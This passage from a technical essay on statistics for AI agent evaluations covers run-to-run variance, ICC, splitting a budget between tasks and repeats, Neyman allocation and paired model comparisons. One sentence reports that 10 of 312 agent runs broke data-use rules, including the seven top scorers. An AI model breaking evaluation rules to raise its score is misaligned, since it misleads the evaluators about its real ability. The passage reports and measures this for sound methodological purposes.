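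Their finding that about five runs are enough comes from this second figure. The reliability of an average over n runs is the share of its variance that reflects real differences between configurations, and it equals n × ICC/(1 + (n − 1) × ICC). With an ICC of 0.46, reaching the customary 0.8 takes 4.7 runs. It takes 6.2 when all completed runs are counted. For individual tasks, counting only genuine attempts, it takes between 4.1 and 54. The 54 comes from a task on which nearly all configurations used the same weak specialist model and scored about the same. "About five" is therefore the number of runs needed to tell these configurations apart on a typical one of these tasks, and it does not show how to divide a budget between tasks and repeats.

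### Why day-long research runs may differ

A model can solve a LeetCode problem in one answer, but an agent in a research run makes hundreds of decisions, each of which affects the next. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two runs of the same agent usually diverge within the first 1% of their text, and they expect longer tasks to amplify these differences. That is plausible, but a longer run also gives an agent time to notice a mistake and try again, so the variance between runs doesn't necessarily grow with length.

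Between-task variance can change with task length as well. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested ten models on 396 tasks with three repeats. For the strongest models, success rates varied at least 2.37 times as much across tasks that take a person 30 minutes to two hours as across tasks of five minutes or less. For mid-range models, the ratio was at most 1.26. One likely reason is that strong models solve nearly all the short tasks, so their success rates on those tasks have little room to vary.

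Research tasks often have graded scores, which can vary widely even on a single problem. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each on the task of improving a program that predicts flight delays. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107 on the paper's accuracy measure, more than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. Retraining a finished program changed its score by only about 0.0002, so almost all the variation came from differences in the programs the agents wrote. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), where agents train language models, Codex's results across three training seeds had a standard deviation of 0.7 points on medical questions and 6.9 points on code. A single value of μ_w can hide differences this large between tasks.

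A few invalid or dishonest runs can also dominate the variance. In *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), Qwen3-14B produced a valid result in only one of three runs on an image-classification task. Its mean accuracy of 0.243 and standard deviation of 0.421 are consistent with one run at about 0.73 and two invalid runs counted as zero. On a game-playing task where all three runs were valid, its scores were almost identical. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that 10 of their 312 runs broke the rules on using data, including the seven with the highest scores. Short coding problems with an automatic judge offer fewer ways for a run to be invalid or break the rules.

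Researchers disagree about how far variances measured in one evaluation can be used for another. Wang recommends that benchmark builders measure them once and publish them so that other users don't have to. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) rejects borrowing variances from another model or set of tasks, because they depend on the combination of model, tasks and evaluation setup. The evidence mostly supports the second view for research runs. Zhou and colleagues measured ICCs ranging from 0.59 to 0.95 even on identical problems. Wang also found that raising the temperature from 0.2 to 0.8 on a code-reasoning benchmark changed which kind of variance dominated the differences between models, while the total stayed about the same.

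Borrowed values are still useful for a first plan, or as a wide prior in a hierarchical model, but it is risky to use them instead of repeats to calculate the final error bar. If the evaluator in the running example borrowed the coding ICC of 0.74, the total variance of 0.24 would imply a run variance of about 0.06 instead of 0.14. The standard error for a fixed benchmark of 60 tasks would then come out as 0.032 instead of the correct 0.048.

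## More tasks or more repeats

Once an evaluator has rough values for the run variance and the between-task variance, the best number of runs per task depends on how much a task costs compared with a run. If building and baselining a task costs c_p and each run costs c_g, an evaluation with N tasks and R runs per task costs N(c_p + R·c_g).

### The best number of runs per task

For a new-task claim, the evaluator wants to make the variance (σ_b² + μ_w/R)/N as small as possible with a total budget B. Spending the whole budget buys N = B/(c_p + R·c_g) tasks. Substituting this for N gives

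variance = (σ_b² + μ_w/R) × (c_p + R·c_g) / B

and multiplying out the brackets gives

variance = (σ_b²c_p + μ_w c_g + R·σ_b²c_g + μ_w c_p/R) / B

The first two terms do not depend on R. The third grows with R, because more runs per task leave money for fewer tasks. The fourth shrinks as R grows, because repeats average out the luck in each task's result. The total is smallest where its derivative with respect to R is zero:

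σ_b²c_g − μ_w c_p/R² = 0

Solving for R gives the best number of runs per task:

R* = √(μ_w c_p / (σ_b² c_g))

Zhou and colleagues take this formula from the theory of two-stage sampling, which also covers surveys that select towns and then households within each town.

If adding tasks costs nothing, c_p is zero and so is R*. Each task needs at least one run, so one run per task is best. A run on a new task helps average out both run-to-run randomness and the choice of tasks, whereas a repeat helps average out only the randomness. This case applies when a benchmark already contains more tasks than the budget can cover, since someone has already paid to build them.

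In the running example, μ_w/σ_b² is 0.14/0.10 = 1.4. If a task costs as much as one run, R* = √1.4 ≈ 1.2. If it costs as much as five runs, R* = √7 ≈ 2.6. R must be a whole number, and going from R to R + 1 runs reduces the variance only if c_p/c_g exceeds R(R + 1) × σ_b²/μ_w. In the example, a second run is therefore worthwhile once a task costs more than 1.4 runs, a third once it costs more than 4.3, and a fourth once it costs more than 8.6.

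Testing several models on the same tasks lowers R*, because the evaluator builds each task only once. With five models, a task that costs as much to build as five runs adds the equivalent of one run per model, so R* falls from 2.6 to 1.2.

### How much the exact number matters

The table shows how much the standard error increases when the number of runs differs from the best whole number, given the same total budget and the variances in the running example.

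| Cost of adding a task | R = 1 | R = 2 | R = 3 | R = 5 | R = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | best | 19% | 35% | 63% | 118% |
| One run | best | 3% | 11% | 26% | 62% |
| Five runs | 11% | 1% | best | 4% | 21% |
| 20 runs | 25% | 8% | 3% | best | 3% |

When each task uses much more of the budget than a run, the choice between more tasks and more repeats hardly matters near the optimum. Suppose each task uses as much as five runs, and a budget of 600 H100-hours covers both tasks and runs. The evaluator could choose eight tasks with two runs each (standard error 0.146), seven with three (0.145) or six with five (0.146). Ten tasks with one run each would give a standard error of 0.155.

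Choosing twice or half of R* increases the sum of the two variance terms that depend on R by 25%. At the optimum, those terms make up at most half of the variance, so the variance rises by at most 12.5% and the standard error by at most 6%. Because R* is proportional to the square root of c_p/c_g, misjudging the cost of a task by a factor of four also raises the standard error by at most 6%, apart from the effect of rounding R to a whole number.

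The same tolerance helps an evaluator who has only a small pilot. Suppose the ICC could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.7 and adding a task uses as much of the budget as five runs. R* then falls from 4.5 to 1.5 as the ICC rises. Three runs per task would give a standard error within 2% of the best if the ICC is 0.2 and within 4% if it is 0.7. A poor choice of repeats raises the standard error more in the top row of the table, where adding a task uses no budget beyond its runs, because every repeat takes a run away from a new task.

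### The most that repeats can achieve

If the agent has already attempted every available task, the evaluator can spend the rest of the budget only on repeats. How useful those repeats are depends on the claim the evaluation is meant to support.

For a fixed-benchmark claim, repeats can make the standard error arbitrarily small, but the variance is μ_w/(NR), so halving the standard error takes four times as many runs. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* reports a 95% interval of ±1.85 percentage points for Qwen3.5-4B on AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems, even with 32 runs per problem.

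For a new-task claim, repeats cannot bring the variance below σ_b²/N. If the running example's agent attempts 20 tasks, its standard error is 0.110 with one run per task, 0.086 with three and 0.079 with six. With unlimited runs it would still be 0.071. Dividing the variance for one run by the variance for unlimited runs gives the variance ceiling, the largest factor by which repeats can reduce the variance:

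variance ceiling = (σ_b² + μ_w) / σ_b² = 1 + μ_w/σ_b²

In the example, the ceiling is 2.4. The width of an interval is proportional to the square root of the variance, so repeats can narrow it by at most 1 − 1/√2.4, or 35%. The ceiling equals 1/ICC, so a published ICC is enough to calculate it.

The first few repeats provide most of the benefit. R runs per task remove a fraction 1 − 1/R of the variance that repeats can remove, which is half with two runs and two-thirds with three. In the example, an evaluator would need seven runs per task to match the precision of running twice as many tasks once each. If the ceiling is below 2, no number of repeats can match the precision gained by doubling the tasks.

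Zhou and colleagues found ceilings below 2 for every model in their main analysis of LeetCode programming problems. The ceilings ranged from 1.05 to 1.71, with a median of 1.34, so unlimited repeats would narrow the interval by 2% to 23%, and by 14% for the median model. The table shows five of these models alongside the running example.

| Agent or model | Success rate | μ_w | σ_b² | Variance ceiling | Most that repeats can narrow the interval |
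|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Turbo | 35% | 0.011 | 0.218 | 1.05 | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 0.030 | 0.215 | 1.14 | 6% |
| Qwen-Plus | 64% | 0.057 | 0.177 | 1.32 | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84% | 0.048 | 0.088 | 1.54 | 19% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81% | 0.064 | 0.090 | 1.71 | 23% |
| Running example | 40% | 0.14 | 0.10 | 2.4 | 35% |

A high ceiling, like a low ICC, does not necessarily mean that a model is erratic. DeepSeek-R1 had a higher ceiling than Qwen-Plus despite its smaller run variance, because it solved most of the problems.

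Changing the prompt moved the ceiling by only 0.05 for the typical model, but other conditions could move it further. Zhou and colleagues note that they used a low temperature and that few of their problems were of middling difficulty for the models. Both keep run variance low. ICCs measured in other agent evaluations imply ceilings from about 1.1 (GPT-6 Astra on computer-use tasks) to about 3.3 (GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions). An evaluator of research agents should therefore calculate the ceiling from a pilot instead of assuming that repeats are nearly worthless. A small pilot gives only a rough value. With two or three runs on half the problems, Zhou and colleagues' estimates differed from the ceiling on the other half by 0.18 to 0.27 on average.

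### Prompt wordings as a third use of the budget

An evaluator can also spend runs on different wordings of the instructions. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, treats prompt wording and run-to-run chance as separate sources of variation, because a model can respond differently to a new format even at a temperature of zero. If each task has V wordings, with R runs of each, the variance of one model's score becomes

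σ_b²/N + σ_v²/V + σ_bv²/(NV) + μ_w/(NVR)

Here σ_v² measures how much a wording raises or lowers the score across all tasks, and σ_bv² measures how much its effect differs from task to task. Adding tasks or repeats does not reduce σ_v²/V.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) uses a decision study to divide a budget between questions, wordings and repeats. A decision study estimates each source of variance from existing data, then projects the standard error of untried designs. Messing put 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, to Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek Chat v3.1 and GPT-4o. Each model answered every question eight times at each combination of five wordings and three temperatures, for a total of 72,000 calls.

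He then used these answers to simulate three ways of spending budgets of various sizes, with 1,000 simulations of each. The first used a single wording and three runs per question, and the second used a single wording and one run. The third used the decision study to choose whether to add questions, wordings or repeats at each budget.

Under the decision study's allocation, small budgets went to more questions, and once all 200 were in use, any further budget went to more wordings. The design with one run of a single wording per question stopped improving when the questions ran out. At large budgets, the design guided by the decision study had about half the typical error of three runs per question. Its 95% intervals contained the correct accuracy at least 98% of the time, compared with 91% to 93% for three runs per question, so its intervals were somewhat wider than necessary.

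Messing's variance estimates show why adding wordings helped more than adding repeats. Wording effects that shift a model's whole score made up about 2% of the variance of a single answer, while chance between repeats made up 20%. But averaging over 200 questions reduces the chance variation without reducing the shift in the whole score. With one wording and one run of each question, the formula above gives a variance of about 0.003 from wording, 0.0005 from the choice of questions and 0.0001 from chance between repeats. Using five wordings would reduce the standard error from about 0.060 to 0.033, but running one wording three times would barely change it.

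These figures depend on the quality of the wordings. A revised version of the study excludes one of the five wordings because it did not tell the model to answer with a letter, which left many answers incomplete. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised the wording-related share of the score's variance to 70%. An evaluator who rewrites instructions should therefore check that each version still sets the same task.

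Each MMLU question needs only a single answer, and the effect of wording may be larger or smaller for an agent that works for hours. If the effect were as large in the running example, the standard error for 60 tasks with one run each would rise from 0.063 to 0.084. The evaluator could reduce it to 0.068 without adding runs by writing five versions of the general instructions and using each for 12 randomly chosen tasks.

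### Reasons to repeat runs anyway

Even when new tasks would give a more precise score, an evaluator may need repeats to estimate the run variance. Zhou and colleagues regard this as the main reason for repeats on their benchmark. An evaluator needs repeats to estimate the fixed-benchmark interval, the ICC or the variance ceiling directly, but can compute a new-task interval without them, because the spread of single results across tasks already includes both task and run variance.

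The evaluator does not have to repeat every task to get a rough estimate. In the running example, 60 runs could cover 50 tasks, with a second run on ten of them, chosen at random. Averaging each task's runs first, and then averaging across tasks, gives a new-task standard error of 0.067, compared with 0.063 for 60 tasks run once each.

Repeats are also necessary to measure how consistently an agent succeeds, because one run per task cannot distinguish agents that have the same mean success rate but differ in consistency. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend pass^k, a measure from the agent benchmark τ-bench of how often an agent succeeds in all of k runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka follow their advice. For k = 2, the average of pass^k over tasks is the square of the mean success rate plus the between-task variance. The agent in the running example therefore succeeds twice in a row on 0.40²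 + 0.10 = 26% of tasks. An agent with the same mean could score as low as 16%, if every task had a success rate of 0.40, or as high as 40%, if it always solved some tasks and never solved the rest.

If someone wants to rely on an agent for one particular task, results on other tasks are a poor substitute for repeats. Three successes in three runs show with 95% confidence only that the success rate is above 37%. Showing that it is above 90% would take 29 successes in 29 runs, which would use 290 H100-hours in the running example.

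Distinguishing models with similar scores on a fixed benchmark also requires repeats. According to Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, a power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues found that detecting a gain of two percentage points on SWE-bench Verified takes about nine sweeps of its 500 tasks, and detecting a gain of one point takes about 36. Nine sweeps are 4,500 runs. A benchmark of 20 tasks with similar run variance would need about as many runs in total, or 225 per task. At 10 H100-hours per run, that is 45,000 H100-hours per model. Repeats can distinguish similar models on coding tasks that take little compute, but an evaluator of day-long research runs usually has to settle for detecting larger differences.

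Finally, tasks can be so expensive to build that spending on repeats gives a more precise score than spending the same money on new tasks. A PostTrainBench run with a leading agent costs roughly $50 in GPU time and model fees. If building a comparable task takes an engineer a week and costs $3,000, the task costs as much as 60 runs. With the running example's variances, the best number of runs per task, R*, is then about 9. One run per task would give a standard error 36% larger than the best design for the same budget.

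For Zhou and colleagues' programming problems, μ_w/σ_b² was only about 0.28, so a task has to cost more before repeats are worthwhile. They calculate that five runs are optimal when a new problem costs about 88 times as much as an answer, or 73 times with another way of averaging across models. If problems were ten times more expensive than that, using five runs would make the interval only 1.3% wider than the best choice would. If they were ten times cheaper, it would be 9% wider. They also say that repeats become worthwhile when a problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as an answer, which is where R* passes 1. But runs come in whole numbers, so a second run reduces the variance only when a problem costs more than about seven times as much as an answer.

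### The habit of running three times

Many evaluators run each task three times, whatever the tasks cost. A similar habit existed earlier in deep reinforcement learning, where researchers train a program by trial and error and repeat the training from different random seeds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports that averages over fewer than five seeds were not unusual. The paper trained one method ten times with identical settings on HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, and split the results into two groups of five. The groups differed so much that a standard test gave p = 0.0016, as if they came from two different methods. The paper recommends no fixed number of seeds, but *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains how to choose one from the error rates that a comparison can tolerate.

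More recent measurements also show that three seeds establish little about a single task. *CRAX* (2026) reports 20 training runs on each of eight simulated environments. The 95% interval averaged about ±40% of the mean with three seeds and ±22% with five. In two environments, the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three because the first three runs happened to give similar results.

In these experiments, researchers draw conclusions about each environment separately, so the seeds are the whole sample. The precision of a score averaged over many tasks, however, depends on the number of tasks as well as the number of repeats. With the running example's variances, three runs per task are best when adding a task uses as much of the budget as 4.3 to 8.6 runs. With the typical variance ratio in Zhou and colleagues' data, about 0.34, the range is 18 to 35 runs. Three is therefore a sensible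 default for an evaluator who has to build new tasks, but a poor choice when unused tasks are available. In the running example, running each task three times would take 83% more runs than running new tasks once each to reach the same precision.

Running a whole benchmark three times is easier to justify, because there are no unused tasks to add. But the spread of the three total scores still doesn't capture the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. Messing notes that MLE-bench and PaperBench both report errors based on this kind of spread, and advises readers to treat those errors as lower bounds on the uncertainty.

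In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict the output of machine learning programs, so that an agent could compare candidate programs without running them all. They tested a baseline agent and five ways of using the predictions on 17 MLE-bench competitions, with three runs of up to 12 hours per competition. Each of the six settings took 51 runs, or up to 612 hours. The baseline reached an average leaderboard percentile of 45.4, and the best method reached 52.1.

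Ko and colleagues calculated standard errors from the three sweep averages, and these ranged from 0.8 to 5.7 points across the six settings. A standard deviation estimated from three values often falls anywhere between about a sixth of the true value and nearly twice it, so this range does not show that some methods were seven times as consistent as others. They also estimated that the best method gained 6.7 points over the baseline, with a standard error of 2.5. This estimate is more informative because they obtained its standard error by resampling the competitions.

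With the running example's variances, 51 competitions run once each would give a new-task standard error of 0.069, compared with 0.093 for 17 competitions run three times each. Adding competitions would have taken Ko and colleagues much more work, however, because they had trained the predictor on an average of about 29,000 programs per competition. An evaluator who is only testing a finished agent does not need to do that training, and would usually do better to run 51 of MLE-bench's 75 competitions once each.

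## Giving some tasks more repeats than others

A second run on a random subset of tasks gives a rough estimate of run variance and can justify a narrower interval around a fixed-benchmark score. Extra runs improve the precision of the score itself most when they go to the tasks where the agent's results vary most.

### Repeating a random subset of tasks

Suppose an agent attempts 60 tasks once each and solves 36. If repeats would always give the same results, its expected score on those tasks is exactly 0.60. But the agent might solve each task half the time. Its expected score would then be 0.50, and it would solve 36 or more tasks in about 8% of evaluations. An interval that is valid in either case has to include both scores.

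Cheng and colleagues narrow the interval by partial replication. The evaluator runs every task once and a random subset a second time, choosing the subset before seeing any results. The average probability that two runs of a task disagree, q, is twice the run variance. If the two runs disagree on few of the repeated tasks, q is probably small, and so is the error of the score.

Their target is the average over a fixed plan of M tasks with L runs each, most of which the evaluator never carries out. The variance of the score around that average is at most

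q(L − 1) / (2LM)

The evaluator replaces q with an upper confidence limit based on the number of disagreements. The table shows the simpler of the two main intervals for 880 tasks with five planned runs each.

| Runs | Disagreements | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 880, no repeats | unknown | ±4.6 points |
| 880 plus 220 repeats | 50 | ±3.7 points |
| 880 plus 220 repeats | 10 | ±2.1 points |
| 880 plus 220 repeats | 0 | ±1.0 points |

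Cheng and colleagues also prove how quickly such intervals can shrink if runs of the same task always agree. With M tasks and t extra runs, where t is at most M, the smallest width that a design covering every task can guarantee is 1/√(M(t + 1)), up to a constant factor. This limit holds even if the evaluator uses earlier results to choose later runs. With no extra runs, the width is proportional to 1/√M, so four times as many tasks halve it. If the evaluator always repeats a quarter of the tasks, t grows with M and the width is proportional to 1/M, so four times as many tasks cut it to a quarter.

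A test of partial replication used recorded results from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. For each of 16 model configurations, the test took five outcomes on each of 880 tasks and treated the average of all 4,400 as the correct score. It then compared partial replication with drawing the same number of outcomes at random from the 4,400, regardless of task. With 1,100 outcomes (880 first runs and 220 repeats), partial replication gave narrower intervals on average for 15 of the 16 configurations. The median reduction in width was 30.6%.

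The 220 repeats let the evaluator show that the score was accurate, but they did not make it much more accurate. Without repeats, using 880 outputs to cover every task once already cut the typical squared error by 89% compared with random sampling, though the interval was 56% wider.

These results depend on having many tasks and models that give consistent outcomes. The typical configuration gave the same outcome all five times on 89% of the tasks. In constructed data where repeats never disagreed and about a tenth of the tasks were repeated, with 128 tasks the intervals were 31% wider than those from random sampling, but with 512 tasks they were 34% narrower. Cheng and colleagues also replayed the coding-agent runs that Bjarnason and colleagues had collected, allowing up to two attempts per planned run. There, partial replication gave narrower intervals in only 6 of 144 comparisons, and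 one likely reason is that the agents' runs disagreed more often.

In the running example, with 50 tasks, ten of them repeated, and five planned runs per task, the simpler interval would be about ±19 points even if all ten pairs agreed. At this scale an evaluator has to rely on approximate standard errors instead. The guarantee also covers only the planned runs. Extending it to the agent's expected performance on the same tasks, with a further 5% risk of error, widens the interval by about 2 points on each side for the 880 tasks and about 9 points for the 50.

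### Matching repeats to the variation in each task

Repeating a task that the agent always solves adds nothing to the precision of a fixed-benchmark score. The score is the average of the task averages, so each task counts equally however many runs it receives. If task i receives n_i runs whose outcomes have standard deviation σ_i = √(p_i(1 − p_i)), the variance of the score is

(1/N²) × Σ σ_i²/n_i

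*TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) calculates the gain from one more run. Adding a run on task i reduces task i's term from σ_i²/n_i to σ_i²/(n_i + 1), a difference of σ_i²/[n_i(n_i + 1)]. The evaluator should give each run to the task with the largest reduction. Doing so evens out the reductions and makes σ_i/n_i about the same for every task, so the best n_i is proportional to σ_i. This is Neyman allocation, which Jerzy Neyman described for surveys in 1934. If a run on task i costs c_i, the evaluator compares the reductions per dollar, and the best n_i is proportional to σ_i/√c_i.

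Suppose a benchmark has four tasks, with success rates of 0.5, 0.5, 0.05 and 0.05. Their standard deviations are 0.5, 0.5, 0.218 and 0.218, so each half-solved task should receive about 35% of the runs and each hard task about 15%. Compared with equal repeats, the variance is

(Σσ_i)² / (N × Σσ_i²) = 1.436² / (4 × 0.595) ≈ 0.87

The ideal allocation therefore cuts the variance by 13%. With 24 runs, the evaluator would give the four tasks 8, 8, 4 and 4 runs instead of 6 each, and the standard error would fall from 0.079 to 0.073.

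Differences in run cost can cancel this advantage. An agent might use its full time limit on the half-solved tasks and give up early on the hard ones. If runs on the half-solved tasks cost four times as much as runs on the hard tasks, σ_i/√c_i is 0.25 for the half-solved tasks and 0.22 for the hard ones, so equal repeats are nearly ideal.

The possible gain depends on how much the run variance differs between tasks. In the running example, if the success rates follow a beta distribution, allocating repeats using perfect knowledge of those rates would reduce the variance of a fixed-benchmark score by about 14%. If half the tasks were ones the agent always or never solved, and the rest were equally variable, the reduction would be 50%.

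### What goes wrong with a small pilot

The evaluator does not know the standard deviations in advance. *Position* (2025), which argues that AI evaluations need a theory of capability, proposes estimating them first. The evaluator runs every question a few times, calculates a sample standard deviation for each, and uses these estimates in Neyman's formula to divide the remaining budget.

With a small pilot, this plug-in rule can stop running tasks too early. If two runs on a task that is solved half the time agree, the sample standard deviation is zero, and the rule gives no further runs to a task that needs more than most. Yamin (2026), in *When and How to Pilot*, studies the same problem in experiments with a treatment group and a control group. If each outcome is a success with probability p, the probability that all m pilot outcomes in a group agree is p^m + (1 − p)^m. He proves that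 there is no limit to how much precision the plug-in rule can lose, however large the pilot. He recommends calculating a confidence interval for each group's standard deviation and using the midpoints in Neyman's formula, which keeps the split near equal until the pilot is informative.

The plug-in rule can do worse than equal allocation even when no estimate is zero. In *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, Cai and Rafi (2022) consider a pilot of 20 normally distributed outcomes, ten in each of two groups. With this pilot, the plug-in rule does worse than equal allocation unless one group's standard deviation is more than 1.43 times the other's.

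*Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling* (Lin, Ham and Bojinov, 2026) derives the exact condition under which its version of two-stage Neyman allocation has a smaller total squared error than equal repeats, for normally distributed scores. With the standard deviations of the four tasks above, the pilot would need at least nine runs per task to meet this condition. At 10 H100-hours per run, the pilot would use at least 360 H100-hours before the main evaluation begins.

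Morikawa and colleagues estimated how often a text classifier made mistakes on real online comments, which they had divided into five groups by the classifier's confidence. With a budget of 2,000 labeled comments, dividing the labels equally among the groups gave 1.2 times the mean squared error of the ideal allocation. A rule that repeatedly chose the group with the largest estimated gain gave 34 times the error of the ideal allocation, because it used most of the budget on one group.

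Their own method stayed within about 8% of the ideal. Before each choice, it randomly draws a plausible variance for every group, so a group with few observations still has a chance of receiving more. But each choice depends on the previous result, so the runs must happen one after another. Forty 10-hour research runs would take 400 hours, nearly 17 days, even with 40 GPUs.

### A two-stage method

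Shen, Li and colleagues, in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, reduce these risks while changing the allocation only once. Their method has five steps:

1. Before any run, the evaluator fixes the size of the pilot and the weight it will have in the final score. Both depend only on the number of tasks and the budget. For an average of eight runs per task, the pilot uses four runs per task and has a weight of about 0.48. For 64 runs per task, the usual values are 16 and 0.22.
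2. The agent attempts every task the same number of times.
3. A hierarchical model, the beta-binomial model used earlier to estimate the ICC, combines the results from all tasks and estimates the run variance of each one.
4. Every task receives one fresh run. Each remaining run goes to the task with the largest v_i/[n_i(n_i + 1)], where v_i is the estimated variance and n_i is the number of second-stage runs the task already has. Because each further run on a task helps less than the previous one, this procedure finds the best allocation in whole runs for the estimated variances.
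5. The evaluator calculates one score from the pilot and another from the fresh runs, averaging within tasks and then across tasks in both cases. The final score combines them using the weight from step 1.

The third step avoids false zeros. If m pilot runs produce S successes, the estimated variance of the next run is

v = (ξκ + S)((1 − ξ)κ + m − S) / [(κ + m)(κ + m + 1)]

where ξ is the mean success rate and κ = (1 − ICC)/ICC. The model averages this expression over all plausible values of ξ and the ICC. If they were known to be 0.40 and 0.42, as in the running example, a task with two successes in four pilot runs would have an estimated variance of 0.21. A task with four failures would have 0.08 instead of zero. Since repeats are proportional to the square root of the variance, the second task would still receive about 60% as many fresh runs as the first.

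The last step matters because pooling all the runs on a task can bias its average. Suppose an agent's true success rate on a task is 0.2, and the evaluator adds four runs only if the first two disagree. The first two runs both fail 64% of the time, leaving the average at 0, and both succeed 4% of the time, leaving it at 1. In the other 32% of cases, the average is 0.5 after two runs and is expected to fall to 0.3 after the four extra runs. The expected average is therefore 0.04 × 1 + 0.32 × 0.3 ≈ 0.14, well below 0.2.

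*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) explains that, in general, an early average keeps more of its weight when fewer observations follow it. In *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) prove that averages are too low when researchers collect more data on whatever has done well so far. Neyman allocation favors variable tasks instead, so the bias can go either way. In the example above, a task with a true rate of 0.8 would score about 0.86. Across the running example's tasks, again assuming a beta distribution, the errors would mostly cancel and leave the overall score about 0.8 points too low. Adding tasks would not remove that error. Shen and colleagues avoid it by combining unbiased pilot and fresh scores, using weights the evaluator fixes before seeing any results.

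### How much precision it gains

Shen and colleagues tested the method on six Qwen models and 18 groups of questions in mathematics, science, coding and other subjects. They collected 1,024 responses to every question from each model, about 8.7 million in total, to estimate the true success rates. One of the 108 pairings of model and question group had no run variance, which left 107. They then simulated evaluations with different budgets. The table shows the average reduction in variance compared with equal repeats. For the plug-in rule, they chose the pilot size and weight that worked best in hindsight.

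| Average runs per task | Plug-in rule | Two-stage method | Perfect knowledge of success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.7% | 12.8% | 59.3% |
| 16 | 7.4% | 19.9% | 60.1% |
| 32 | 8.1% | 27.0% | 60.5% |
| 64 | 8.5% | 33.6% | 60.7% |

The method achieved about a fifth of the possible gain with eight runs per task and just over half with 64. A 12.8% reduction in variance narrows an interval by only 7%, and a 33.6% reduction narrows it by 19%. The method did worse than equal repeats for one pairing, at two of the four budgets, by at most 2.4%. In that pairing, the model solved most questions either nearly always or nearly never, and the pilot was too short to identify the exceptions reliably.

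The possible gains of about 60% are much larger than the 14% in the running example because a minority of questions produced most of the run variance in these tests. With research agents, the variance may be spread more evenly across tasks. An evaluator can check this by applying the variance ratio from the four-task example to success rates from an earlier evaluation with many repeats. Success rates from a small pilot would exaggerate the possible gain, because some tasks would appear to always succeed or always fail just by chance.

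### Starting second-stage runs early

The final allocation depends on the whole pilot, so one slow run can leave other machines idle. Shen and colleagues therefore developed an asynchronous version, which starts the pilot runs first. As their results arrive, the software updates a provisional allocation and uses free machines to start second-stage runs that will probably be needed. Once the pilot is complete, the software calculates the final allocation, starts any missing runs and discards any second-stage runs that the allocation doesn't include.

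Every run gets a number before it starts. If the final allocation gives a task three fresh runs, the evaluator must use runs 1, 2 and 3, even if run 4 finishes first. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time, and its successes take nine hours while its failures take three. An evaluator who needs one result but starts two runs and keeps the first to finish would record a success only when both runs succeed, so the measured success rate would be 0.25 instead of 0.50.

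In timing tests on eight GPUs with an average of eight runs per question, the evaluation took 34% longer than equal repeats when it waited for the whole pilot to finish, and 11% longer when it ran asynchronously. Equal repeats with enough extra runs to give roughly the same precision took only 4% longer, so the method was not worthwhile at that budget. It was worthwhile with 16 or more runs per question. At 64 runs, the asynchronous version took 7% longer than the original equal-repeat evaluation, while the equal-repeat evaluation with extra runs took 43% longer.

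These times exclude scoring, and the models only answered questions. A discarded run wasted little computation in these tests, but on a research task it could waste up to 10 H100-hours. An evaluator whose few GPUs are always busy gains nothing from starting runs early.

### When equal repeats are good enough

At three runs per task, the method can rarely give some tasks more repeats than others. If the pilot uses two of the three, the remaining run is the fresh one that every task must receive. If the pilot uses one, the allocation is based on a single success or failure per task. With the running example's mean and ICC, the estimated variance is 0.16 after a success and 0.13 after a failure. The difference is too small to justify giving any task a third fresh run before every task has had its second, so all tasks receive two. The method could change the allocation for an agent that rarely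 succeeds, because a single success would then identify an unusually variable task.

Better-placed repeats also do little for a new-task claim, because they do not reduce the between-task variance. In the running example, with 20 tasks and 60 runs, placing repeats with perfect knowledge of the success rates would reduce the new-task standard error only from 0.086 to 0.084. The effect would be even smaller on the programming problems Zhou and colleagues studied, where removing a third of the run variance from an evaluation with five runs per problem would narrow the typical model's interval by about 1%.

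Neyman allocation is also designed only to estimate an average. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) shows that it is not generally the best design when an evaluator makes a decision from accumulating results. Neyman allocation also gives few runs to tasks the agent rarely solves, although a single success on one of them may matter most in a safety evaluation. Morikawa and colleagues recommend setting a minimum number of observations for each group in such cases.

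In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch (2026) builds a similar precaution into software from the UK AI Security Institute, which repeats each item until its interval is narrow enough or stops shrinking. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, the software multiplies the interval's width by five before deciding whether to stop, which allows more chances to observe a rare success. In nine tests with about 200 items and ten planned runs per item, early stopping would have saved 57% to 97% of the runs and changed the score by 0.6 points on average. All nine success rates or scores were too high to trigger the precaution, which Pilditch tested separately.

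## Comparing models across shared tasks, scaffolds and benchmarks

Many evaluations are run to find out which of several models is best, so the differences between scores matter more than the scores themselves. Measuring a difference takes fewer tasks if every model attempts the same ones. A task that is hard for all the models lowers all their scores, so it has little effect on the gaps between them.

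### What cancels when models share tasks

Suppose models A and B each attempt the same N tasks R times. On each task the evaluator subtracts B's success rate from A's, and the average of the N differences is the measured gap. The true gap varies from task to task, with variance σ_d². Chance in the runs adds μ_w/R for each model, because the two models' runs are independent. For a new-task claim, the variance of the measured gap is therefore

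paired variance = (σ_d² + 2μ_w/R) / N

If both models have between-task variance σ_b², and ρ is the correlation between their true success rates across tasks, Miller's covariance formula becomes

σ_d² = 2σ_b²(1 − ρ)

Shared difficulty raises ρ and so lowers σ_d². The remaining σ_d² is the model-by-task interaction, which arises because A does relatively well on some tasks and B on others. Run variance does not cancel, and it counts twice because both models contribute to it.

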